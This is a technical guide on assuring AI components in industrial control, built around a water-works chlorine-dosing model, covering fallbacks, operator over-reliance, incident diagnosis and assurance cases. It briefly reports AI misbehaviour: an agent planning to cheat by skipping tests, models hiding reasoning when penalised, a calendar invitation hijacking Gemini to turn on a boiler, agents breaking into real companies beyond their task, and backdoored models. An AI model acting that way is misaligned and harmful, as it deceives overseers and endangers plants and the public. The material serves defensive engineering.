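False handovers happen partly because designers often approximate the recoverable set with a simple fixed shape that a computer can check quickly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such shapes remain conservative for nonlinear systems, so the monitor takes control from the AI in conditions that were recoverable. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller in the traditional Simplex design then keeps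 control permanently, so one false handover would end the AI's benefits until somebody intervened. Operators who find this annoying may be tempted to loosen the threshold, and they should have to recalculate the margin first.

Manual operation is the last fallback, and it gets worse with disuse. NCSC asks owners whether they have a clear and tested procedure for it. The works could run one shift a month without the model and time how long the operators take to notice a planted fault. If they take six hours, the four hours assumed in the tank calculation is too short.

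Some systems also cannot be stopped safely. Cutting the power to the pendulum makes it fall, so its simple controller has to keep balancing it. A waterworks that stops dosing sends out undisinfected water, and one that shuts off the flow may leave a town's hospitals and fire hydrants without water. The fallback in such systems has to keep working for days, and engineers have to test it as thoroughly as the main controller. Stored water lets the waterworks close the outlet from the treatment line for a while without cutting off the town.

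Finally, an attacker can use the override. If an emergency password lifts every limit, stealing that password is easier than defeating the limits. Override designs often combine the power to take control away from the AI with the power to raise limits, and the works should separate them. Any operator should be able to take control away from the AI with a switch on the wall, because the worst result is a day on the fallback. Raising a dose limit should require two people at the PLC's cabinet, and the higher limit should expire at the end of the shift. NCSC also advises that any attempt to use an emergency account should set off the security team's most serious alarm. An attacker might still trigger the fallback to cause disruption or because the fallback is easier to attack, so the works should investigate repeated handovers even when each one ends safely.

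### When human approval fails

Many owners rely on a person to approve what the AI proposes, but that person can do more than approve or reject. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an air traffic controller can do with a recommendation: accept it, override it, change it, ask a colleague or pilot to verify it, switch off part of the AI, or call technical support. These options help only if the person recognises that something is wrong, and experiments give reason to doubt that they will.

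*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
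|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, so the study measures how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, and that advice was probably wrong more often than a plant would tolerate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found a much smaller effect. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points.

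Those last figures show why operator approval can look more effective than it is. People with a good AI adviser may do better on average, and the works would see that improvement in its records. But the works added the approval step for the rare occasions when the model is wrong, and on those occasions its advice makes people perform worse. Good average performance is therefore not a reason for an engineer to count the operator as an independent barrier.

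Accepting the AI's recommended dose and choosing another should also take the same number of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A works creates the same effect if the operator's screen has a large "accept" button but asks for a typed reason whenever the operator chooses another dose.

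It may also help to change when and how operators see the AI's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports the commissioning rule that operators write down their own dose first. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang et al. (2024) found that professional pilots relied less blindly on recommendations when the system supported their reasoning continuously instead of only presenting an answer, though the benefit was sensitive to the change from normal flight to an emergency. None of the participants in these studies ran a water works, where an operator, unlike a radiologist, can get an answer within minutes from a chlorine test.

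Operator approval is therefore useful when the operator can take an independent measurement, has enough time to do so and can easily refuse. It adds almost nothing when the model acts every few seconds, or when all the evidence on the screen comes from the model. The dose limits have to hold in either case.

### The first hour of an incident

Suppose an operator's hand test shows 0.4 milligrams of chlorine per litre while the screen shows 1.0 and the model recommends a lower dose. The operator can act before knowing whether the cause is an attack, a broken sensor or a bad model. The times below are invented targets.

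| Minutes | Step | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Isolate | Turn the switch that removes the model's authority; unplug its network cable and the vendor's link |
| 5 to 20 | Fall back | Set the dose from the seasonal table; close the outlet if the chlorine is below the minimum; repeat the hand test |
| 20 to 40 | Preserve evidence | Leave the model's server switched on; copy its memory, logs, inputs and outputs; photograph the screens |
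| 40 to 60 | Restore | Compare the PLC's program with the stored copy; start an approved model version on a clean spare server, in observe-only mode |

Two people on shift can do the first two steps at the same time. An operator working alone should correct the dose first, because underdosed water leaves the works every minute, while the intruder may already have been there for weeks.

How much a site can disconnect depends on how its network was designed, and NCSC describes three strategies. A site with one undivided network can disconnect only by cutting every outside connection. A site with proper zones can cut a single service, such as the vendor's access, and leave the rest running. A site with hardware-enforced one-way links may be able to keep sending out its readings while it isolates everything else, so that people elsewhere can still monitor the plant. NCSC also tells owners to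 check their contracts in advance, since a supplier who normally helps remotely may have to travel to the site.

Restarting the server would clear malware from its memory, as in the design by Abdi and colleagues, but would also erase evidence of the intrusion. Unplugging the network cable stops the intruder and keeps the memory intact. The spare server then lets the works recover without touching the original. Staff should write down the hand-test results immediately, because the chlorine in a stored sample keeps breaking down.

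A known good version is one that somebody approved and hashed before the trouble began, with a copy stored where the plant's network can't reach it. In an opinion piece for the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy recommends that owners capture safe system states routinely, and contrasts attacks that take minutes with recoveries that take months. His company sells such services, but the advice costs little to follow. It can be hard to tell which versions predate the trouble. If an attacker edited the training records last summer, the last two or three versions of the dosing model may all contain the same backdoor. The PLC's program is easier to verify, because it rarely changes and an engineer can read it. By the end of the hour, the works should have restored its conventional controls to a state it can verify, and the model should not regain authority until investigators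 have found the cause.

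## Diagnosing a failure: attack, integration fault or model misbehaviour

An hour into an incident, the water works should be dosing safely without the model, but its staff may still not know what went wrong. They need to find out before they reconnect the model, because each possible cause needs a different repair.

### Four questions, in order

Investigators can work through four questions. The table lists the records needed to answer each one. The works has to start collecting most of these records long before anything fails.

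| Question | Records needed | What a problem points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone alter the model, its configuration or its hardware? | Approved hashes of the model, serving software and PLC program; daily hashes of the training data; a copy of the server's memory; login and update logs | Tampering, or an update that nobody approved |
| 2. Were the inputs true? | The sensor's own display or memory; hand-test results; calibration and maintenance notes | False data or a broken sensor |
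| 3. Were the connections and timing right? | Each input as the model received it, with the times it left the sensor and arrived; the list of tags and units; alarm, bypass and handover logs | Careless integration |
| 4. Does the unaltered model repeat the action on replay? | The exact version and settings; complete inputs and outputs; for a language model, also its prompts, the documents it read and its calls to other software | Model misbehaviour, if the first three questions found nothing |

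The order matters because a replay alone can't separate the causes. A model with a backdoor and a sound model that received a false reading will both repeat the bad dose on replay. An investigator who starts with the replay will therefore tend to blame the model.

Investigators should answer all four questions even if the first one reveals a problem, because an intruder's changes to a server may have nothing to do with the dose. If a record is missing, the answer is "unknown". The works should not treat the gap as evidence that the model misbehaved, since an intruder may have deleted the record.

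Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend similar records for software agents: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs can include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works out what to do. In one OpenAI evaluation, this text revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour, so an innocent-looking chain of thought doesn't rule out misbehaviour.

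### A chlorine overdose, step by step

Suppose the trip at the water works cuts power to the dosing pump at 2:40 one July morning. At 2:20 the operator had entered the model's recommended dose of 4.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, instead of the usual 2.0. The water used up 1.0 milligram per litre, leaving 3.2, above the trip's limit of 2.5.

The investigators first look for alterations. The model file, serving software and PLC program match their approved hashes, and the server returns the expected doses for the 20 reference inputs. The training records match the hashes the works stored each midnight, which makes a backdoor less likely.

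They then test the sensors, which are all accurate. The chlorine sensor's own memory holds a reading of 1.0 at 2:10, so the sensor was measuring the water correctly before the operator entered the dose.

The model's input log, however, contains a chlorine reading of 0.3, timestamped 1:50, when a technician was rinsing the probe. The link froze at that moment, and the software kept supplying the 0.3 reading. The model therefore calculated a dose for water that appeared to have lost most of its chlorine.

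An attacker could have produced the same symptom by recording the 1:50 message and sending it repeatedly, but then the gateway's log would contain later copies with the same running number. The log contains no messages after 1:50, which points to a frozen link.

Finally, the investigators replay the night's inputs on a test machine. The model recommends 4.2 every time with a chlorine reading of 0.3, but 2.0 when they change only that reading to 1.0. The cause is careless integration, and the fix is to make the software discard old readings. If the model had recommended 4.2 even with the correct reading, the failure would have been model misbehaviour.

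### When one replay is not enough

Correcting one fault at a time can mislead investigators if there are two. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. If one match is enough to burn the forest, it would have burned even if one arsonist had not dropped his match. An investigator who simply asks whether the forest would have burned without each arsonist would therefore clear them both.

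Suppose the turbidity reading was also wrong that night. The works can replay all four combinations:

| Chlorine reading | Turbidity reading | Recommended dose | Does the trip fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Wrong | 4.6 | Yes |
| Corrected | Wrong | 3.9 | Yes |
| Stale | Corrected | 4.2 | Yes |
| Corrected | Corrected | 2.0 | No |

Correcting only one of the two wrong readings doesn't prevent the overdose, so a hurried investigator might dismiss both. Elimelech and colleagues instead look for a sufficient explanation, which is a smallest set of inputs that reproduces the failure when every other input is set to a neutral value. If the neutral values are the correct readings, each wrong reading is a sufficient explanation by itself, so the works must repair both faults.

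Four inputs give only 16 combinations to try, but the number doubles with each extra input. The team therefore also developed a faster, approximate search, which they tested on a simulated car steering around obstacles. Both methods need a record of the sensor readings during the failure, not just a log of the model's outputs.

Replays of the assistant are less conclusive, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a false answer in 5% of runs, ten replays will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The works would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the false answer. The supplier may also have replaced the model in the meantime, in which case no number of replays will show how the old one behaved. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep old versions for a set period.

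### How the causes compare

The table compares the causes on the evidence available so far.

| | Ordinary security weakness | Tampering with the AI | Careless integration | Model misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Many recorded attacks, but no reliable rate | Many experiments; no known rate of physical harm | Common in software bug reports; no rate for plants | Some vehicle records; no rate for plants |
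| Severity so far | Flooding and lost production | Effects on real equipment in tests | A death in Tempe | A serious injury in San Francisco |
| Spread | Every device with the same password or key | Every site that installs the same altered model | Often one site, unless an installer repeats the mistake | Every unit with the same version |
| Repeatability | Whenever the attacker returns | Whenever the trigger or false input appears | Whenever the same conditions recur | Usually exact for the dosing model, variable for a language model |
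| Detection | Login records and network monitoring | Hashes, independent sensors and tests across the full range | Timestamps and tracing of data | Replay, once the other causes are excluded |
| Repair | Close the entry point | Restore a clean model or a true input | Reconnect or reconfigure | Retrain, restrict or remove the model |

The severity row describes individual cases and doesn't rank the causes. A dose of 4.2 milligrams does the same harm whatever caused it, so severity depends mainly on what the component controls and what protects the plant from that component.

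One faulty model can affect many sites at once. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. If 100 water works install the same dosing model, a storm could cause dosing errors at all of them on the same day, leaving no unaffected neighbour to borrow staff from.

The frequency row has the largest gaps. Filling them would require knowing how many failures each cause produced and how many AI components were in use at the time. None of the main public records contains both figures.

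### What Waterfall's 57 attacks include

The most useful count of cyberattacks with physical effects comes from Waterfall Security Solutions and the incident repository ICS STRIVE. Their *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 such attacks for 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Waterfall has a commercial interest because it sells one-way gateways for industrial networks, but the full list is public, so readers can check it.

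Most of the entries have little to do with AI components in control loops. Many concern factories that stopped because an attack disabled their office systems, and several concern newspapers that couldn't print. Only two involve water: the opened gate at the Norwegian dam and a Canadian utility where attackers tampered with water pressure. None of the summaries mentions an injury.

Peterson (2026), in *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, cautions against reading much into year-to-year changes. Attacks by states and politically motivated hackers did double, as the report says, but only from 7 to 14, and attacks by states alone fell from 6 to 3. He notes that ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, caused 45 of the attacks in 2024 and 23 in 2025, which largely explains the overall fall.

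The list includes only publicly disclosed, deliberate attacks. It leaves out errors and software failures, so it can't show whether attacks are more common than integration faults or model misbehaviour. Neither the Tempe crash nor a real version of the chlorine overdose would qualify. The list also omits a December 2025 attack on more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites because the power stayed on, even though the attackers disabled control equipment.

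Public accounts are also becoming less informative. In 65% of cases, Ginter and colleagues couldn't tell how the attack had impaired physical operations. They suspect that lawyers advise companies to disclose only the minimum, and they point out that incidents reported to regulators usually remain anonymous.

They still doubt that companies are concealing a huge number of serious attacks. Their best argument is that people notice power outages. They also cite a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 330 respondents reported about ten outages or degradations of engineering systems in a year. They consider this a small number, but it is 3% of the respondents. At that rate, 57 events a year worldwide would mean that only 1,900 industrial organisations exist. The survey also counted accidents and minor problems, so it doesn't prove that attacks are heavily under-reported,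 but it is weak support for the view that they aren't.

### Whether tampering with AI has caused physical harm

None of the 57 entries describes tampering with a machine-learned component. The closest is the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in the Red Sea, which Ginter and colleagues attribute to false GPS signals. That was tampering with an input, but nothing in the entry suggests a machine-learned model was involved.

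This absence is limited evidence. About 20 of the 57 reports had enough detail to show how the physical effects came about. Even if one attack in ten had involved tampering with AI, a random sample of 20 would contain no such case about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). The detailed reports also aren't a random sample, and a list for a single year can't rule out cases elsewhere.

Researchers have operated real equipment this way only in tests, such as one in which a calendar invitation made Gemini turn on a boiler. An assessor should therefore treat tampering with AI as a demonstrated method of attack, though this list contains no confirmed case of it causing physical harm.

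### What AI incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections of AI failures, is of limited help in finding the other causes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, where an incident is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Nearly every entry names the organisation involved and summarises what happened, but the fields for technical causes are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently.

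Even a complete entry might not separate an attack from an accident. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the database. Its definition of an AI failure covers both accidental mistakes and weaknesses that attackers exploit, so an engineer can't use the 874 incidents to learn which cause is more common. The study also concentrates on general-purpose software and leaves out strictly safety-critical fields such as industrial control.

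Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 recorded attacks on AI, of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. These percentages cover only known attacks and don't show how many caused physical harm. Many other attacks go unreported or are discovered only after the system is in use.

Ezell and colleagues explain that more entries of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the databases rely mainly on public information and voluntary reports. These rarely include an agent's prompts, chain of thought or browser history, and without such records an investigator can't answer the third and fourth questions in the diagnostic procedure.

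Without the number of systems in use, which statisticians call exposure, incident counts can make the less safe group look safer. Suppose 10,000 plants without AI have 50 incidents in a year, and 100 plants with AI have two. The plants without AI have 25 times as many incidents, but their rate is 0.5%, compared with 2% for the plants with AI.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Vehicle safety records are more detailed because manufacturers have to report certain crashes and defects to regulators. They include a clear example in which an unaltered system made a misjudgement and serious harm followed.

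On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before hitting her. The taxi was travelling at 18.6 mph. Carrier Management (2024) reports that its left wheel ran over her before it stopped, and that it could then have stayed where it was.

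Instead, the software classified the frontal impact as a side collision and began to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes how the woman's lower legs were visible to a camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. It also had the car's location wrong and did not recognise that the car was already in the kerbside lane. The taxi moved at up to 7.7 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

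Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the vehicle's maintenance, and it attributed the dragging to the system's errors. The camera supplied an accurate image and, unlike in Tempe, there was no safety driver who failed to take over. The case therefore fits model misbehaviour better than the other causes. The fit is imperfect because engineers presumably wrote the rule to pull over after a side collision, and the location error might count as an integration fault.

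Most of this evidence comes from investigators Cruise hired. Koopman's (2024) separate safety analysis relied on the same published investigation. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that wrote the main report represented both Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

### What the Cruise recall adds

The first accounts of the crash were also incomplete. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's early communications with some regulators said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but didn't mention the dragging. A database entry based on those communications would have described an unavoidable collision and omitted the error that made it worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise acknowledges.

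Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. Because the defect was spread across identical units, every car with that software could have made the same mistake as the one that hit the woman. A later recall for unexpected braking covered all 1,194 vehicles in Cruise's US fleet, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The recall is also unusual because Cruise estimated how often the problem might recur. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* puts the estimate at no more than one similar collision with a risk of serious injury in about 10 million miles. At 100 miles a day each, one car would take 274 years to cover that distance, but a fleet of 950 would take 105 days. An assessor who judges a rare failure by testing one unit will therefore underestimate the risk to the public.

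Identical software can also make repairs quicker. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, records that Cruise sent its correction to its supervised test cars over the air. A waterworks could receive a corrected model just as quickly, though it would have to test the new version before relying on it.

### The test incidents of July 2026

Two sets of incidents made public in July 2026 had mixed causes. In separate cybersecurity tests, AI agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack and broke into those of real companies. Writing in POWER, Simonovich describes the attacks as side effects of pursuing another goal, with no indication that anyone had aimed the agents at those companies. The targets were computer systems, and he describes no effect on physical equipment.

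Nothing indicates that anyone had altered the models, so checking the first question in the diagnostic procedure reveals no problem. Checking the third does, because the barriers around the tests were misconfigured or too weak. The agents had also exceeded their task, which is model misbehaviour. They reached the companies only because both faults were present. Each fault needs its own repair, because a better barrier doesn't make an agent keep to its task.

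Simonovich argues that operators of critical infrastructure should treat these incidents as near misses. The comparison has limits, because the tests asked the agents to attack computers, which an agent that schedules maintenance initially has no reason to do. But agents can also cause damage during ordinary work. Ezell and colleagues mention one with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. A plant that gives an agent a login and a goal should therefore not rely on the agent to stay within its task.

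### The case for ordinary security first

A small utility has good reasons to spend first on passwords, firewalls and network zones. Known attacks on conventional controllers show that weaknesses in these defences cause physical damage, and the fixes are cheap and well understood. They also protect the AI component, since an intruder on the model's server can change the dose without knowing anything about machine learning.

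Attackers also have little reason to spend months poisoning a model while a default password still works. Ginter and colleagues expect even state-backed attackers to use the simplest and cheapest method that achieves their aim. According to Dragos, the threat to conventional controls is growing too. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes its finding that several groups are now studying how to disrupt physical processes, though Dragos sells protection against such groups.

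This position relies on the small number of harms recorded so far, which is a poor guide to what would happen if AI components had more authority. Waterfall's list excludes misbehaviour by definition, and a plant's AI has few chances to cause harm directly if it only advises.

### The case for preparing for misbehaviour

Suppose a dosing model makes a recommendation every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, and one in 10,000 is unsafe. If operators catch 90% of the unsafe recommendations, they miss about one a year. If the model sets the dose itself, it applies between 10 and 11 unsafe doses a year. Across 100 sites where the same model sets the dose, the total would be about 1,050 a year, with no attacker and no weakness that a security team could fix.

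Limits in the PLC would stop many of these doses from causing harm. But the arithmetic shows how misbehaviour could overtake other causes of failure even if models don't get worse, because the number of failures it causes depends on how much authority owners grant the model as well as how often the model is wrong. The test incidents suggest a further problem with agents, which can find ways to act that nobody thought to restrict.

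How soon this matters depends on how quickly owners hand over decisions, and they may be slow to do so in industrial plants. Ginter and colleagues observe that engineering teams are unwilling to install even automatic intrusion prevention, because it might mistake legitimate activity for an attack and interfere with a critical function. But people buy robots and vehicles to act without constant approval, so the owner of a robot fleet has more reason to worry about misbehaviour today than the operator of the water works.

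### The case against dividing causes at all

A third group of researchers argues that it is a mistake to look for a single cause. The chlorine overdose required a frozen link, software that kept an old value, a screen that didn't show the value's age, an operator who accepted twice the usual dose, and a PLC limit high enough to allow it. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented it. The label "careless integration" leaves out most of them.

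The electricity-grid example from Thapa and colleagues has the same problem. Parts of it could count as prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, model misuse or deception of an operator, but none of these labels explains how the harm spread. Thapa and colleagues add that unclear responsibility between vendor and operator can delay the diagnosis.

Other industries already investigate accidents in this way. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme for finding causes at four levels, from the unsafe act to the influence of the organisation. In their own framework for AI agents, an incident is a chain of design choices, surrounding conditions and errors by the agent. They acknowledge that these categories overlap, and advise investigators to choose whichever one suggests a useful correction.

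That advice also answers the objection that a technician can't repair "the whole system" and needs to know whether to replace a cable or reject a model. The works should record the fault that started the overdose and every protection that failed to stop it. Staff can use the first entry to decide what to repair and the others to see where the next fault could get through.

### Controls that help whatever the cause

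Some controls don't require the works to know which cause is most likely.

| Control | Attack | Integration fault | Model misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits in the PLC | Yes, if the attacker can't change them | Yes | Yes |
| Independent trip | Yes, against overdosing | Yes, against overdosing | Yes, against overdosing |
| Tested fallback and a switch that removes the model's authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
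| Protected log of inputs and outputs | Helps to find the cause | Helps to find the cause | Helps to find the cause |
| Strong passwords and few open connections | Yes | No | Only against an agent that tries to reach other systems |
| Signatures and hashes | Yes, against altered files | Only if somebody installs the wrong file | No |
| Tests of units, tags and timing | Little | Yes | No |
| Tests of the model across its full operating range | May reveal a backdoor | No | Yes |
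| Retraining | Only with clean data | Only for some kinds of drift | Sometimes |

The first three controls limit harm from all the causes, so the works should have them in place before it relies on the model. The log doesn't prevent harm by itself, but without it the investigators would have found a correct sensor, an unaltered model and a dose of 4.2 milligrams, with nothing to show how they were connected. They might have retrained a sound model and left the frozen link in place.

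## Building and testing the assurance case

The water works now has dose limits, a trip, signed model files, sensor checks and the results of a commissioning trial. Somebody still has to decide whether this is enough for operators to rely on the model. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use.

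### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines one method for building an assurance case. A claim is a precise statement about the system and its surroundings. An argument divides a claim into smaller claims that together should prove it, then divides those again, forming a tree. Each branch has to end in evidence, an openly stated assumption, or an accepted risk.

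Evidence often proves less than people think, so Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from what the result means. For example, "a tester attacked the model's server for five days and found no way in" is a measurement. The assurance case for the works has to support the claim that intruders can't get in, so somebody has to justify drawing that conclusion from the test.

One way to weigh that step is to compare how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a five-day test by an expert misses a weakness 20% of the time. A clean result is then five times as likely on a secure server as on an insecure one (1 ÷ 0.2). If a quick automated scan misses the weakness 80% of the time, the ratio is only 1.25, so a clean scan should barely raise confidence that the server is secure.

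A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would make a claim or a step in the argument fail. Whoever writes the case must refute each defeater, change the system, or record the doubt as a remaining risk. This counteracts confirmation bias in the people who judge the case, which *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) considers a valid concern about traditional cases.

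### A short case for the dosing model

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a general top claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Nobody can test that until it has details. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the model version, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. The works could write:

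"Operators may use version 12 of the dosing model for advice while the river is between 6 and 16 degrees. Chlorine will rise to a harmful level no more than once in 2,000 years and fall to a harmful level no more than once in 100 years."

The case then has a branch for each cause of failure.

| Cause | Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security weakness | Outsiders can reach the model's server only through the exchange zone | Site inventory, penetration test | Nobody has added a connection since the inventory | Another forgotten modem |
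| Tampering | The approved model is running and its readings are true | Signature, daily reference inputs, hand-tested samples | The vendor's signing key is safe | A backdoor with a trigger that no test included |
| Careless integration | Each reading arrives at the right input, in the right unit and on time | Tag tests on site, frozen-sensor and timing tests | Nobody has changed the wiring since | A replacement probe that reports in Fahrenheit |
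| Model misbehaviour | With true readings, the model rarely recommends an unsafe dose | Observe-only trial, tests across the full range | The river still behaves as it did in the trial | A new factory that releases ammonia upstream |

The four claims don't automatically prove the top one, because small errors in different branches can add up. Suppose the case allows sensors to read 0.2 milligrams per litre too high and the model to recommend 0.2 too little. Both branches pass, but the water could end up 0.4 milligrams per litre short. The case also needs evidence that the plant can tolerate the combined error.

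Some of the evidence has to come from the vendor, because only the vendor can see how it trained the model. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases. The works can do the same if the vendor's assumptions hold on its site. If the vendor assumes that somebody tests a water sample every four hours, but the works does so only every eight, the vendor's conclusion doesn't apply to the works.

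### Joining the safety and security analyses

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out which commands would be dangerous if they were wrong, missing or late. In a threat analysis, they work out who could cause those failures and how. Separate teams often do the two analyses, but the threat team needs the hazard list to know what an attacker would want to achieve.

| Dangerous condition | Possible accident | Possible attacker | Protection |
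|---|---|---|---|
| Dose too low | A chlorine reading from the wrong tag | Somebody who controls the sensors' gateway | Minimum dose in the PLC, low-chlorine alarm, hand tests |
| Dose too high | A temperature reading in the wrong unit | An intruder on the model's server, if an operator enters the false figure | Maximum dose in the PLC, trip |
| No dosing while water flows | A broken pump | Somebody with the technician's laptop | Closing the outlet |
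| Dose rises too late in a storm | A slow server | Somebody who floods the server with traffic | Seasonal dose table |

The safety team also needs the threat team's results. In one visit, an attacker with the technician's laptop could lower the PLC's minimum dose and falsify the operator's screen to hide the low-chlorine alarm. The only remaining check would be the hand test, which may be eight hours away. Without the threat team's results, a safety engineer might count the minimum dose and the alarm as two separate protections against underdosing. The attack is a good reason to buy the fourth chlorine sensor with its own alarm, which might seem unnecessary to a safety engineer thinking only about random faults.

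A security measure can also create hazards. If the PLC rejects readings that lack a valid authentication code, the plant loses its readings when the key expires, even though every sensor still works.

The people who understand the AI model may not understand the plant. *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, reports examples of weak risk management in companies' development and use of AI. Havtil wants companies to close the competence gap between technology developers and safety experts, and has told them that its rules on risk and safety barriers also apply to AI.

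### When an urgent patch invalidates the safety tests

Suppose the vendor announces a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the model's server without logging in. A patch is ready, but staff ran all the timing and frozen-sensor tests on the old software. If they install the patch today, they can no longer rely on those tests, but spending two weeks testing it first would leave the server open to attack.

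The works can avoid the choice by disconnecting the server and dosing from the seasonal table while staff install and test the patch. This would use 3.6 kilograms of extra chlorine a day, or about 50 kilograms over two weeks, which is well worth it to avoid both risks.

A flaw in the PLC is harder to handle, because the fallback needs the PLC too. The works could block the vulnerable function at the firewall, test the patch on the spare PLC and then swap it with the live one. Managers should decide in advance who may approve such a change, since the safety engineer and the security engineer will probably disagree.

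### What 30,000 clean trials prove

The misbehaviour branch depends on how often the model recommends an unsafe dose. If it does so in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it passes n independent trials without an unsafe dose is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the works needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial produces an unsafe dose, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the works would need about 47,000 trials.

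Running 30,000 trials takes 104 days at one recommendation every five minutes. The vendor replaces the model every three months, so no version would be in use long enough to complete its trial. Replaying last year's 8,760 hourly records is faster, but finding no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,900, and the vendor may have trained the model on those records.

The trials must also be independent, but river water changes little in five minutes. If conditions change noticeably once a day, 104 days provide closer to 104 independent trials than 30,000. The bound is then about 3%, almost 300 times higher than with 30,000 independent trials.

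Even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean more than ten unsafe recommendations a year. If operators followed every recommendation, the works would need 300 years of failure-free trials to support its target of one harmful low level in 100 years.

### Why the bound does not apply to an attacker

The trials must represent the conditions in which the model will work, because the failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the model. Random trials can miss failures that an attacker can cause by choosing the inputs. Suppose a backdoor responds to one combination of readings in a billion. The chance that 30,000 random trials include that combination is about 0.003%, so the model will almost certainly pass, but an attacker who knows the combination and can send it will trigger the backdoor every time.

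A vendor might make the same mistake by claiming that a clean result on the acceptance test, which covers 160,000 evenly spaced combinations of readings, shows a failure rate below 3 in 160,000. The formula doesn't apply because the combinations are not a random sample of real conditions.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
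| Simulation | How the system behaves in conditions that are rare or too dangerous to create | That the simulator matches the real river, or that the wiring is right |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests (real controllers with simulated sensors) | Timing, handovers and responses to broken equipment | Behaviour in situations nobody thought to simulate |
| Penetration tests | That a particular team could or couldn't get in within a set time | That no way in exists, or that none will appear later |
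| Adversarial tests | How well the system resists known attacks on models | How well it resists new ones |
| Formal proof | That a property holds for every input, including an attacker's | That the equipment and its surroundings match the assumptions of the proof |
| Field monitoring | Whether the system works in real conditions and the assumptions still hold | That a rare failure won't happen tomorrow |

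Formal proof is the only one of these that can cover every input an attacker might choose, but it works best on simple parts. An engineer could prove that the PLC's program never requests a dose below the minimum, whatever number it receives. The proof would no longer apply if an intruder replaced the program, so the case also needs evidence that the program is unchanged.

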